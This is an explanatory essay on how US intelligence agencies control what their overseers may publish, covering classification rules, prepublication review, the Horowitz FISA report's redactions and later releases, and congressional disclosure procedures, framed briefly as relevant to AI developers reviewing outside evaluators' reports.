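# How overseen agencies control what their overseers can publish, and whether AI developers would do the same

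## Who owns the secrets in an oversight report

When an official report criticises a United States intelligence agency, that agency usually decides which of the report's sentences the public may read. Several public bodies examine secret intelligence work and can see a great deal of it, but their reports draw on classified information, which the executive branch has formally restricted because its release could damage national security. Before such a report comes out, the agencies mark what must stay secret. AI developers do a similar confidentiality review of reports by the outside evaluators who test their models. The agencies' record is therefore also relevant to how far the public can rely on an AI evaluator when the company being evaluated reads the findings first and can cut them.

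The American overseers, which examine an organisation's conduct and report on it, are of three kinds. The Senate and House intelligence committees are made up of elected legislators chosen by party leaders, and each committee answers to its own chamber. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a small executive-branch agency that reviews how counterterrorism programmes affect privacy and civil liberties. The President appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and it reports to the President and Congress. Inspectors general work inside the agencies they oversee and report to both the agency's head and Congress. The President nominates and the Senate confirms the inspectors general of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the large departments, but at some agencies, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency, the agency's head appoints the inspector general.

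### How a report inherits its secrecy

The rules come from *Executive Order 13526* (2009), President Barack Obama's directive to the executive branch. A later President could replace it, but none seems to have done so by early October 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives unit that supervises the system, still cites the order as the source of the rules in an August 2026 post, *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*.

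Only certain officials may classify information in the first place: the President, the Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates, and officials to whom they have delegated the power in writing. Hundreds of defence officials hold this power, according to an Air Force notice described in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. To classify information, an official must find that the government owns, produced or controls it and that it falls into one of eight categories, which include military plans, foreign government information, and intelligence sources and methods. The official must also reasonably expect its unauthorised release to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top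 Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information should leave it unclassified.

The agency that makes this first decision is called the originating agency. Anyone who later incorporates, paraphrases or restates classified material in a new document must carry over its markings, a practice known as derivative classification. For example, an investigator might read forty secret cables and write one paragraph about them in her own words. If the paragraph restates what is secret in the cables, it carries their marking as soon as she writes it, even though nobody at the agency has seen it. If the cables came from three agencies, all three have a claim on the paragraph. She needs no special authority to apply the marking, because the order requires her to "observe and respect original classification decisions", but she has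 no power to remove it.

The power to declassify information belongs to the official who first classified it, that official's successor or supervisor, and anyone the originating agency has authorised in writing. The Director of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence community, may also declassify intelligence material after consulting the head of the agency concerned. Being an overseer does not confer this power, so a board may be unable to publish a report that it researched and wrote itself.

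The order directly binds the executive branch, including the Board and the inspectors general. It affects Congress only indirectly, by requiring officials who send classified information outside the executive branch to ensure equivalent protection there. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* therefore distinguishes procedures in which Congress makes the final decision from those in which the President or the originating agency does.

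The order also covers information that still meets the standard for secrecy but that the public has a strong interest in seeing. It treats such cases as exceptional and lets the agency head or a designated senior official decide whether the public interest outweighs the need for secrecy. That decision is discretionary, and the order creates no right to go to court over it. The head of an agency may therefore judge how much the public needs to know about misconduct there.

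### The ban on classifying to conceal

The White House order forbids classifying information, or keeping it classified, to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency".

Enforcement stays almost entirely inside the executive branch. The Director of the Information Security Oversight Office, whom the Archivist of the United States appoints with the President's approval, may require an agency to declassify information that it classified in breach of the order. The agency can appeal to the President, and the information stays classified during the appeal. Officials who break the rule knowingly, wilfully or negligently face penalties ranging from a reprimand to removal, but under the order the Director reports violations to the agency's own leadership so that it can take corrective steps. People with authorised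 access to a document may challenge its classification and appeal to an interagency panel. The order itself gives nobody a right to sue over a breach.

Another limit of the ban is that it depends on the reviewer's purpose. A passage about the treatment of a prisoner at a secret site may both embarrass the agency and help a reader locate the site. A reviewer who removes it to protect the location breaks no rule, even if colleagues are glad to avoid the embarrassment. Outsiders who see only a blank space cannot tell which reason the reviewer had. *An Open Letter to Current Federal National Security Employees Regarding Classification*, by The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, faces this difficulty. It refers to "numerous allegations" that officials use classification to hide embarrassing information, among other abuses, and leaves open whether any particular allegation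 is true.

Much unnecessary secrecy is probably accidental rather than an attempt to hide something. ExecutiveGov reports that Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg, in a memo of 5 October 2026, blamed outdated procedures for "incorrect classifications". The Air Force notice described high error rates and frequent overclassification. The effect on an overseer is much the same, because a mistaken marking on a source document carries over into the report just as a correct one does.

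### Declassification, accuracy and prepublication review

In declassification review, originating agencies decide which classified parts of a document may become public. An oversight report goes through this review, and the overseer ordinarily cannot ignore the result.

In an accuracy review, the overseen agency reads a draft and comments on its facts, and the overseer can accept or reject each correction. This review is easy to confuse with secrecy review because the agency may read the same draft for both. It may object that a sentence is both unfair and secret, but only the claim of secrecy carries a power to remove the sentence.

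Prepublication review requires current and former holders of secrets to submit their own writing for clearance before they publish it, usually for life. Judge Niemeyer (2021), in *Edgar v. Haines*, described the system at four agencies. The CIA requires its current and former employees to submit anything meant for the public that mentions the agency, or intelligence activities on a subject about which the author had access to classified information. Its secrecy agreement also covers fiction. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence asks for any publication that discusses the office, the intelligence community or national security. The CIA and that office aim to finish within 30 days and the National Security Agency within 25, though the CIA's rules allow longer for long or complex manuscripts. Authors can appeal the result within the agency. The American Civil Liberties Union,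 which helped to bring the case, says on its page *Edgar v. Haines* that the system binds "millions of current and former government employees".

This duty can also apply to overseers' staff. A retired investigator from the CIA inspector general's office who wants to write about a passage that reviewers cut from a report would have to send the manuscript to the CIA.

Five former employees challenged the review system as a violation of the First and Fifth Amendments, arguing that it gave officials sweeping discretion to suppress speech and set no binding deadlines. Melvin Goodman, who worked at the CIA from 1966 to 1990, said that the agency had spent eleven months on his latest book and that he believed all of its changes were meant to spare it embarrassment. Mark Fallon, formerly of the Defense Department, made a similar complaint about a manuscript that was under review from January to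 August 2017. He said some of the cuts concerned material already in unclassified congressional reports. Richard Immerman appealed and eventually published roughly 80 percent of what the agencies had first removed. Timothy Edgar thought some of the cuts to his book on surveillance were unjustified, but he accepted them because he did not want to delay the book and wanted to stay on good terms with the reviewers.

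The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled unanimously for the agencies in June 2021. It accepted that the rules could deter a person "of ordinary firmness" from speaking, so the five could sue. On the merits, it followed *Snepp v. United States*, the 1980 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a CIA officer's secrecy agreement as a reasonable way to protect secrets. Judge Niemeyer compared the process to a funnel, in which authors must submit a broad range of material so that the agencies can find the narrow part that is classified or sensitive. The court considered target dates sufficient and said that a few slow reviews of long manuscripts did not invalidate the policies as a whole. It also found that the five had given up their First Amendment right to contest the duty to submit when they signed the agreements.

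The challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The ACLU (2022) answered the waiver argument by saying that the authors had already left public service and that their duties came mainly from agency policies and regulations, and less from the agreements they had signed. The Justice Department (2022) relied on *Snepp*, and the Court declined to take the case.

The five challenged the policies as written, so the court did not have to decide whether the agencies made any particular cut to protect a source or a reputation. Goodman's and Fallon's accounts therefore remain allegations. Immerman's account is harder to dismiss. If it is right, the agencies themselves dropped most of the cuts they had first insisted on, and only because an author had the patience to appeal.

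### The security case for agency control

The argument for letting the agency decide starts with the agency's knowledge. An agency has a "broader understanding of what may expose classified information and confidential sources" than an individual author does, as Niemeyer put it, quoting *Snepp*. An overseer is better informed than most authors but may still know less than the agency. A committee that has read every file on one programme may not know which other operations rely on the same informant, or how much a hostile intelligence service has already worked out.

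Facts that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined, which is why the White House order allows agencies to classify a compilation of unclassified items. Suppose a report gives the month of a meeting in one chapter, mentions in another that an informant attended, and records in a footnote that the informant had just returned from abroad. No single detail identifies the informant, but a foreign security service could do so by combining all three with the guest list and border records. A writer who checked each sentence separately could miss this risk.

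Even if newspapers have already printed a secret, readers cannot be sure of it until someone with official knowledge repeats it. The Fourth Circuit used this reasoning to justify cutting publicly available material from former officials' books, and it presumably applies at least as strongly to a report from a congressional committee or an inspector general. Informants and foreign governments also have to trust the agencies to keep their confidences. One careless report could lead people it never mentioned to stop helping the agencies.

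Release is also hard to undo. The order lets an agency reclassify officially released information only if the agency can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention, which is hardly possible with a published report. A wrongly withheld paragraph can still come out the next year. This difference favours caution, but delay can also do harm. The Fourth Circuit itself acknowledged that a drawn-out review could hold speech back until "its only relevance was to historians".

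These are good reasons to let an agency read the draft and object, but weaker reasons to give it the final decision on what is published, because the people who best understand the danger in a report are often the people whose conduct it describes. Someone else could hear their objections and then decide, though that person would know less about the risks.

### What dependence means

Here, an overseer is dependent if it needs the consent of the party it oversees to speak publicly. This is narrower than a general lack of independence. A committee might choose its own subjects, see every document it asks for, reach harsh conclusions that the agency cannot soften, and deliver them in secret to everyone with the right clearance. It would still be dependent if the agency controlled what it could publish.

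An overseer depends on an agency's reviewers even when they cut only what they honestly think is dangerous, because they still control what it can publish, and it knows this while drafting. Edgar gave in on his cuts for the sake of a publication date and a working relationship. A board or an inspector general that will bring the same agency another report next year has the same two reasons to give in, and how strong those reasons are depends on what it can do if the agency refuses to clear a passage.

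## How an agency reviews an overseer's draft

An agency's reviewers examine an overseer's draft after the investigation is over but before the public has seen the result. This review is unusually visible in the case of the Justice Department inspector general's 2019 report on the surveillance of Carter Page, because officials later released many of the passages that reviewers had first blacked out.

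Page had advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order to monitor him under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets a secret court approve surveillance of suspected agents of foreign powers. The FBI later obtained three renewals. Its applications relied partly on the "Steele dossier", reports on Trump and Russia by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research Democrats had funded. Michael Horowitz, who headed the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), examined whether the FBI had given the court accurate information.

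### From finished draft to publication

Investigators first mark each paragraph and footnote, carrying over the classification marks from their sources and using "(U)" for passages that they believe contain nothing secret. These marks are provisional until the agencies that the information came from have seen the passages. Horowitz's team had read more than a million documents, including some that other American and foreign agencies had given the FBI, so the FBI could not expect to clear the whole draft alone. According to DOJ OIG's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019), the office sent the draft to the Department and the FBI, and where appropriate to other agencies, for declassification review and final markings.

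Horowitz told several congressional committees on 25 June 2019 that the investigation was nearly complete, and he submitted the draft for review on 13 September, according to The Daily Signal's *Grassley Suspects ‘Deep State’ Responsible for Delay in FISA Abuse Report*. The following week he told a House committee that Attorney General William Barr had a draft of the factual findings and that the review was only beginning, the Washington Examiner's *Horowitz lays out next steps in FISA report process* reported. In his letter of 13 September, which the Washington Examiner's *‘God knows why’* quotes, he wrote that once the reviewers had marked the draft, his office would prepare public and classified versions and arrange further reviews "for accuracy and comment purposes". In a letter of 24 October, he wrote that he now expected few redactions and saw no need for separate classified and public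 versions, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ inspector general says report on alleged FISA abuses ‘nearing completion’*.

The Department and the FBI checked the draft for accuracy. Most of the witnesses invited to read the portions about their own testimony did so. Page also asked to see a draft, but DOJ OIG offered him only brief notice of the release date. The FBI (2019) signed a formal reply on 6 December, which DOJ OIG printed as an appendix. DOJ OIG's original public version carries a classification reviewer's stamp dated 8 December. DOJ OIG (2019) announced the report's release on 9 December, 87 days after it sent the draft out for review.

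Between marking and publication, reviewers propose redactions, and the overseer can accept a cut, ask for the reason, or offer wording that makes the same point without revealing the secret. If a draft names the foreign service that supplied a warning, for example, the two sides might settle on "a foreign government". Glenn Fine, an earlier Justice Department inspector general, told an interviewer that "we push for explanations" so that nobody could use classification to avoid embarrassment. The Federation of American Scientists reported that he thought his office had been "pretty successful". Little is public about the talks over Horowitz's draft. Fox News reported that the FBI and the Department disagreed over redactions, but an unnamed Department official told the network that the two were working together smoothly.

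If the talks fail, the overseer can take the dispute to the agency's head, the Director of National Intelligence and ultimately the President, all of whom are in the executive branch. Occasionally the official under scrutiny decides what is secret. The Cipher Brief describes how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the subject of a December 2025 inspector general's report on his use of the messaging app Signal, had himself determined that the information he sent did not require classification.

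Horowitz's report eventually had two versions, a classified one that senators with access could read and a redacted one for everyone else. DOJ OIG said the redactions covered information that the FBI and other agencies considered classified or "too sensitive for public release". The second category may be wider than the first, and the White House order's ban on using classification for concealment does not obviously apply to it.

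The boxes covered much less than some people had feared. Jason Chaffetz, a former Republican congressman, had speculated that reviewers might redact 10 to 20 percent of the report, but only a few dozen of its 535 footnotes contained redactions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Top Republicans ask spy chief to unmask classified footnotes*. Severe criticism of the FBI also got through the FBI's own review. Horowitz's 2019 testimony, *DOJ OIG FISA Report*, lists 7 significant inaccuracies and omissions in the first application and 17 in total by the last.

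### What officials released afterwards

Within days, by 20 December 2019, the Department and the FBI had decided that some details about "Person 1", an important source for the dossier, and the dates of the surveillance applications could be published after all. DOJ OIG restored the text and listed the changes at the front of a revised version.

On 28 January 2020 two Republican committee chairmen who had read the classified report, Charles Grassley and Ron Johnson, asked Barr to declassify four footnotes. They called parts of the public version "misleading" because the hidden footnotes contradicted them (Chairmen of the Senate Homeland Security and Finance Committees, 2020). They wrote to Barr because Trump had given him power in May 2019 to declassify material on this subject, including other agencies' material, without waiting for those agencies to agree.

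On 2 April, Boyd (2020) released three of the four footnotes for the Justice Department, with a few words still blacked out. Stamps on two of them show that a reviewer had cleared them on 6 March, almost four weeks earlier. Boyd held back the fourth because it raised "unique and significant concerns", but said the Department might release more of it or substitute a summary. On 15 April, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI 2020) released part of the fourth, along with text from more than thirty others, in a letter from its acting director. The office had consulted the heads of the relevant intelligence agencies, and Barr agreed to the release of the Department's material.

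Readers now learned from footnote 302 that an FBI document had mentioned a rumour that Person 1 was a former Russian intelligence officer. According to footnote 334, Steele's main source had told the FBI that his or her contacts were friends to talk with about current events rather than a network of sources. Footnote 342 described one report that Russian intelligence might have targeted Steele's company, and another that two people linked to Russian intelligence knew of his election research by early July 2016. Footnote 350 described three warnings in 2017 that the dossier might contain Russian disinformation. In Boyd's version of footnote 350, the day and month of two of these warnings were blacked out, but the dates became public two weeks later.

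The new text mostly supplied evidence for a criticism already in the public version, that the FBI had done too little, given what was in its files, to examine whether Russia was feeding Steele false information. The New York Times' *New Details Hint at Risk of Russian Misinformation in Dossier* (2020) described the footnotes as adding context to that worry. Readers who had to take Horowitz's word in December for what the files contained could see some of it by April.

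### Five ways review can change a report

A reviewer can change what the public learns without making anyone write a false sentence, most simply by deleting words. In footnote 21 of Horowitz's report, reviewers removed "and physical searches" from a sentence about the surveillance of Page. The sentence remained true but no longer disclosed that agents had secretly searched his property as well as monitoring him. A later release can expose such a deletion, and so can a cleared person who compares the classified and public versions. That comparison would also show whether the cuts fell mainly on embarrassing passages. In this report, reviewers seem to have cut passages that helped the FBI as well as ones that could embarrass it. Some people suspected that Joseph Mifsud, a professor who figured in the origins of the investigation, had been working with the FBI. Reviewers withheld at least part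 of footnote 464, which recorded that another agency had told the FBI it had no relationship with him.

Delay can make a report less useful even if its text doesn't change. Showing who caused a delay would require a dated log of each submission and reply. The public dates for Horowitz's report are not enough to establish this. The report had been expected in June 2019, but Horowitz attributed part of the lateness to witnesses who had only recently agreed to interviews, and the 87 days of review covered a draft of more than 400 pages and probably included the accuracy review. The question of who caused the delay is more pressing for his office's report on the FBI's use of Section 215 orders for business records from 2007 through 2009, which came out only in May 2015.

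The two sides may also agree on substitute wording, such as the summary that Boyd considered for footnote 342. A substitute can be accurate and still soften the point. Suppose a classified draft recorded that the agency's lawyers had twice warned that a programme was illegal, and the public version stated that "some officials raised legal questions". People who read only the public version couldn't tell how much had been left out. They could see the change if they had the successive drafts, or a list of changes like the one at the front of DOJ OIG's revised report. One change on that list replaced "had no discussion" with "did not recall any discussion or mention". The office made that correction itself, for reasons unrelated to secrecy, but an overseer could list negotiated wording in the same way.

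Selective release is harder to judge. An agency, or the officials above it, can clear the facts that help their side and keep the rest secret. The releases of April 2020 invite that suspicion because Trump's appointees declassified material that cast doubt on an investigation of his campaign, and did so at the request of two senators from his party, Grassley and Johnson. The senators first claimed that the footnotes "confirmed" the dossier was the product of Russian disinformation. Sobel (2020), in *What Is and Isn’t New in the Unredacted Footnotes*, pointed out that the footnotes showed only that the FBI had received reports to that effect, and that readers could not judge how reliable the reports were because many sources remained blacked out. The senators' second statement, five days after their first, was more careful.

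But the same release contained facts that weakened the senators' first claim. An FBI analyst had no information that anyone had penetrated Steele's network, and the person behind one of the warnings had no known special access to Russian intelligence. The release is therefore weak evidence that the choice of what to release was one-sided. To show that it was, someone with clearance would have to find equally sensitive passages that supported the other side and stayed secret.

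Finally, an overseer that expects a dispute over a passage can make it vague or leave it out before any reviewer sees it, without the agency doing anything. It might also put the secret details in footnotes, so that the main text stays intact if reviewers cut them. The four footnotes that the senators wanted would fit this pattern, though there is no evidence that Horowitz's office planned it. When an overseer has left out details in advance, the public version has no redaction to show it, and comparing it with the classified version would not help because neither contains them. The evidence would have to come from early drafts, internal emails or the staff who wrote them, whose own accounts may need prepublication review.

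### A worked illustration of the bargaining

The figures in this example are invented. Congress will soon vote on renewing a surveillance programme, and an overseer has just finished a report on it. To the overseer, the full report is worth 100 if it comes out before the vote and 40 if it comes out afterwards. The agency wants redactions that would lower the report's value by *r*. If the overseer accepts them, it publishes on time and gets 100 − *r*. If it refuses and goes on to win every argument, it publishes the full report after the vote and gets 40. It therefore does better to accept whenever

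100 − *r* > 40, or *r* < 60.

If redactions reduce the report's value by 60, the overseer does equally well by accepting or contesting them. The agency can therefore obtain redactions that reduce the value by up to 60 without persuading anyone that they are necessary. If the overseer doubts it would win every argument, and expects a late report worth only 25, the limit rises to 75.

Now suppose that an independent expert would uphold redactions that remove 10 points of the report's value, while the agency's reviewers ask for redactions that remove 45. The overseer accepts the reviewers' redactions, because a report worth 55 before the vote is better than one worth 40 after it. As a result, 35 points' worth of text is removed that the expert would have kept. The overseer could keep arguing after publication, much as the senators did over Horowitz's footnotes. If it eventually got that text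 restored, when the text was worth two-fifths as much, it would regain 14 points. That prospect makes it even more willing to publish the shortened version first.

A deadline that binds the agency can change the result. Suppose the agency has 60 days, ending before the vote, to justify each redaction to an independent official, and the overseer may publish whatever the official has not agreed to withhold by then. The overseer can now refuse the agency's list and still publish on time. If the official upholds only the redactions that reduce the report's value by 10, the overseer will have a report worth 90, so it has no reason to accept a larger loss in a private settlement. A weaker rule might require the agency to finish by day 60 but let its redactions stand. The reviewers could then wait until the last day to return the same list, which reduces the report's value by 45, and the overseer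 would be left with 55, as before.

The stronger rule creates a security risk because reviewers in a hurry could overlook a dangerous detail, which the overseer would then publish. A long report might need more than 60 days, or the official might need the power to grant a short extension for a specified passage.

The agency in this example doesn't need to threaten anyone, or even know when the vote is. Its reviewers have other work, and they can expect more blame for letting a secret out than for withholding a paragraph a year too long. An honest reviewer who is cautious and overworked could still ask for redactions that cause a loss of 45 and take months to discuss them. In a December 2014 study, the intelligence community's inspector general reported no case in which officials had used classification to conceal wrongdoing or prevent embarrassment. The Federation of American Scientists'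 *IC Inspector General Finds No Overclassification* called it surprising that the study had not found any unnecessary classification. Even if the study was right about motives, the overseer's choice in the example would be the same.

### How well this fits the research

The strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading comes from *Protecting Rights from Within?*, in which Stanford law professor Shirin Sinnar compared five inspector general reviews of counterterrorism practices after the September 2001 attacks. The reviews differed greatly in independence and rigour, but the best of them made public what lawsuits and Congress had not. One concerned national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand records without first going to a judge. Advocacy groups had sued unsuccessfully to learn how many the FBI issued, and the FBI had significantly understated the number to Congress. Sinnar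 recounts that the Justice Department's inspector general published the scale of the practice and disclosed that the FBI had sometimes bypassed the legal process altogether.

If agencies could use review to remove whatever embarrassed them, they would probably have removed those facts. Their publication, along with Horowitz's 17 errors and omissions, is good evidence that review does not routinely strip reports of their most important content. It is weaker evidence about smaller losses, since a published report does not show what the overseer gave up to get it published.

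Sinnar's later article, *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* (2015), argued that relatively independent reviewers can change policy by informing Congress, the courts and the public, who then press the agency to act. She thought this route was largely unavailable where secrecy was greatest. If so, redactions do the most harm to overseers of the most secret programmes, who cannot count on much outside pressure unless they publish.

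The political theorist Rahul Sagar is more doubtful about overseers. In the introduction to his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he asks whether citizens should rely on Congress to oversee state secrecy. According to a summary by the Georgetown Institute for Women, Peace and Security, he argues that legislators and judges often defer to the executive because they lack the relevant information and cannot tell how much harm a disclosure would do. Only part of this fits the Page report. Horowitz and the two senators had the information, since they had read the classified text, but they lacked the power to release it. It is less clear whether they could have judged the harm. Part of footnote 342 was public thirteen days after Boyd's warning about it. The remaining redactions may have dealt with the danger, or Boyd may have overstated it, but an outsider has no way to find out.

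According to the Claremont Review of Books, Sagar also rejects letting a small group of legislators see everything, because the public would come to suspect them too. Grassley and Johnson gave some grounds for that worry. For more than ten weeks, they could tell the public that hidden footnotes contradicted the report, and nobody without access could check. When the text came out, it did not support their first account.

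They did get the text released, but they had unusual help. Trump and Barr had the power to overrule the FBI's reviewers, and both had criticised the Russia investigation and had their own reasons to want its failings known. An inspector general whose report embarrassed the President or the Attorney General could not have expected the same help.

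## Congressional committees and their power to publish over objection

Unlike an inspector general, a congressional intelligence committee can publish classified information over the President's objection if its chamber agrees. The Senate gave its committee this power in 1976, and the House gave its committee a similar one in 1977. Both committees have nearly always negotiated with the executive branch instead.

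### Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400

Senate Resolution 400 created the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, and section 8 governs the disclosure of secrets. The Senate almost dropped the power to publish over an objection while drafting the resolution. *To Create a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (Raiford, 1976) recounts that one Senate committee approved a version containing the power by 12 votes to 0, and that a second committee then replaced it, by 5 votes to 4, with a version that omitted the power. Senate leaders restored the power in a compromise, which the Senate passed by 72 to 22 on 19 May 1976.

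The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Rules of Procedure* (2017) reprint the section as later amended. It works as follows:

1. Any member of the committee may ask for a vote on disclosing information, and the committee must meet to vote within five days. It decides whether disclosure would serve the public interest.
2. Extra steps apply if the executive branch classified the information, submitted it to the committee and wants it kept secret. The committee must then tell the Senate's majority and minority leaders about its vote and consult them before it notifies the President.
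3. The President has five days from the notice. If he does not object in that time, the committee may publish.
4. To object, the President must personally write to the committee, give reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure.
5. The committee, by majority vote, or the two leaders acting together may then refer the dispute to the full Senate.
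6. After a committee referral, the chairman reports the matter on the next day the Senate sits. On the fourth sitting day after that, the Senate goes into closed session, and it must finish by the end of the ninth.
7. The Senate votes immediately afterwards in open session, without debate and without revealing the information. It can approve disclosure, forbid it, or return the question to the committee, whose decision is then final. It can also treat different parts of the information differently.

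The fifth step is optional. Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate's Procedures for Releasing Classified Information*, a post on a blog about congressional law, notes that the resolution neither requires a referral nor sets a deadline for one. A President's objection therefore blocks release if the committee and the leaders do nothing. If everyone acted immediately and the Senate sat every weekday, the procedure would take less than four weeks, compared with the 87 days that reviewers had Horowitz's draft on the Page surveillance.

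The second step is open to dispute when the committee wrote the report itself. The executive branch did not "submit" the report, but it did submit the cables and interview records the report draws on, and under its own rules the secrets in those documents stay classified when someone restates them. A committee could plausibly claim that a finding such as "the programme produced little useful intelligence" is its own information and needs only a committee vote. That claim would be harder to make about a paragraph naming the country where the programme operated.

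A senator who disagrees with the committee cannot invoke section 8 on their own. The resolution forbids members to disclose such information before the committee votes, and afterward they may disclose it only as the section allows. The Senate's ethics committee investigates breaches and can recommend censure or expulsion for a senator and dismissal for an employee.

### How the House rule differs

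Clause 11(g) of House Rule X, as printed in the current House manual, gives the House committee its power. The opening steps are almost the same as in the Senate. The committee votes, notifies the President, and waits five days, during which the President can object personally in writing, with reasons. But the House committee does not have to consult party leaders first, and only the committee can refer the dispute to the full House.

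The House then votes on whether to meet in closed session, where members debate the committee's recommendation for at most two hours. They vote on the recommendation in open session without revealing the information. If they reject it, the matter goes back to the committee for a new recommendation. The Senate can let its committee make the final decision, but the House committee cannot publish over the President's objection without the House's permission.

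The House also requires every representative to swear, before seeing any classified information, not to disclose it except as the House or its rules allow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). The Senate does not require this oath of senators, although its staff must sign secrecy agreements.

Neither procedure declassifies the information it releases. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) explained that declassification is a function of the executive branch and that the House rule authorises public disclosure of information that is still classified. An official who wanted to repeat the published passage could therefore still have to submit it for prepublication review.

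### What the Speech or Debate Clause protects

Under the Constitution, members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for any speech or debate in either chamber. A President therefore cannot prosecute senators for voting in committee to disclose information.

The leading case arose from the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. In June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read from the papers at a subcommittee meeting and placed them in its public record. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause protected what he did at the meeting. The clause also protected an aide for help that would have been a legislative act if the senator had done it himself. But it did not protect Gravel's arrangement with a private publisher, because publishing a book was not part of the Senate's work.

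The Supreme Court later kept the boundary in roughly the same place. In *Doe v. McMillan* (1973), it protected the members and staff who had prepared a committee report and voted to publish it, but not necessarily the officials who distributed it to the public. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), it held that a senator could be sued over what he said in newsletters and a press release. A representative who reads a secret paragraph aloud at a hearing therefore has much stronger legal protection than one who emails it to a reporter.

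The Speech or Debate Clause stops other branches from punishing members of Congress for their legislative acts, but the Senate and House can punish their own members. The clause also gives Congress no right to receive further secret documents, so a President who cannot prosecute a committee can still try to stop sending it documents, as Gerald Ford did in 1975.

### The disputes of 1975 and 1976

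Newspaper reports in December 1974 that the CIA had spied on Americans at home led both chambers of Congress to set up temporary committees to investigate. Frank Church chaired the Senate's, and Otis Pike chaired the House's from July 1975. The White House wanted to approve every document that either committee received, according to Unredacted's *From Otis Pike to Devin Nunes* (2018).

Pike resisted from the start. He told the CIA's director, William Colby, that his committee would keep its own security standards and could declassify documents on its own authority, according to *Looking for a Rogue Elephant*. Gerald Haines, who wrote it, was the CIA's historian, and he describes the agency's complaints at length. CIA staff found Pike's requests silly and his deadlines impossible. On 22 September 1975, for example, the committee asked for every document on a series of covert operations, that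 day if possible.

By then the two sides were already fighting over four words in a CIA study, part of which the committee wanted to publish. The study examined how American intelligence had missed the signs of the October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. *Time of Investigations Part 2*, an internal history by the National Security Agency, identifies the words as "and greater communications security". Colby tried to keep them secret because they concerned intercepted Egyptian radio messages. Anyone who knew that Egypt had tightened its communications security before the war could infer from them that the Americans had been listening closely enough to notice.

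The committee voted to release the words anyway. On 12 September a Justice Department official announced that the administration would give the committee no more classified material. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi (*The CIA's Constitutional Crisis*, 2017) call the security objection false. They point out that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had leaked the same information to two writers, whose biography of him had been out for a year. This evidence weakens Kissinger's case more than Colby's, because a published CIA study would have confirmed what the biography only claimed.

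Ford's legal position was weak. The CIA's lawyers advised on 22 September that courts would probably uphold the committee's subpoena and were unlikely to order members of Congress not to report what they had found. They could not see "any realistic way in which the Agency can come out the winner". Republicans on the committee also warned the White House that they would side with Pike in the dispute over access.

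Pike nevertheless settled. He and Ford confirmed an agreement on 29 September that the committee would get its documents on loan, without details such as intelligence sources and methods. If an agency objected to the committee publishing something, the President would decide. Pike's inquiry had only four months left, and a lawsuit could have used up most of them, so settling now was worth more than winning later, as in the earlier worked example. By 3 October the CIA had supplied 80 of the documents he had requested, with 188 lines blanked out.

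The September agreement became an obstacle when Pike tried to publish his final report. Ford wrote on 15 January 1976 that publication would harm national security, and he argued that, under the agreement, the report itself was a classified document that needed his approval. Pike thought the agreement covered the documents he had borrowed, not his committee's conclusions. The House sided with Ford by 246 votes to 124, and Ford refused to approve the release. On 16 February *The Village Voice* published long extracts from a leaked copy.

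An NSA paper attributes the failure to issue the report partly to a premature leak. But the House had voted to block the report's release more than two weeks before the *Village Voice* published extracts, though earlier newspaper stories about the report may have influenced the vote. Dissenting members of Pike's committee, in a statement kept by the Gerald R. Ford Library, rejected the majority's description of the executive branch as uncooperative and said the committee had received an exceptional amount of classified material. Some representatives may have voted against Pike because they distrusted his committee, regardless of whether they thought a President had the right to stop a report.

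Church had more success. His committee investigated alleged CIA plots to assassinate foreign leaders, and Ford asked it to keep its report secret. The Senate discussed the report in closed session on 20 November 1975, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate*. The Senate did not vote on publication, and the committee released the report the same day. Another Church Committee report included some information that the executive branch had not agreed to declassify, according to the NSA paper.

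Church and Pike faced the same President in the same months, and neither had section 8 or clause 11(g). One important difference was that Pike had given the President the final decision on publication in exchange for documents. Another was that the Senate let its committee publish, while the House stopped its own. When the House created a permanent intelligence committee in 1977, it reversed Pike's terms, so the President could object but the House would decide.

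### Why the Senate has apparently never voted

Point of Order found no case in which the full Senate had voted under section 8. The list of the Senate's secret sessions supports this. A section 8 vote requires a secret session, and none of those listed between the passage of the resolution and the end of 2014 concerned a dispute over a disclosure by the intelligence committee. There is no sign of a Senate vote since then. The Congressional Research Service's summary of declassification procedures, updated in December 2025, mentions no use of section 8, but this is weak evidence because the summary also omits the House votes of 2018.

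The Senate committee that first reported the resolution predicted that disagreements would reach the full chamber "only rarely", though Church thought that important ones should. More surprisingly, the Intelligence Committee does not seem to have even started the process. Bob Graham, who chaired it from 2001 to January 2003, said that it held no vote to declassify anything in his time, and a 2013 article in the Anchorage Daily News reported that it had never used the provision.

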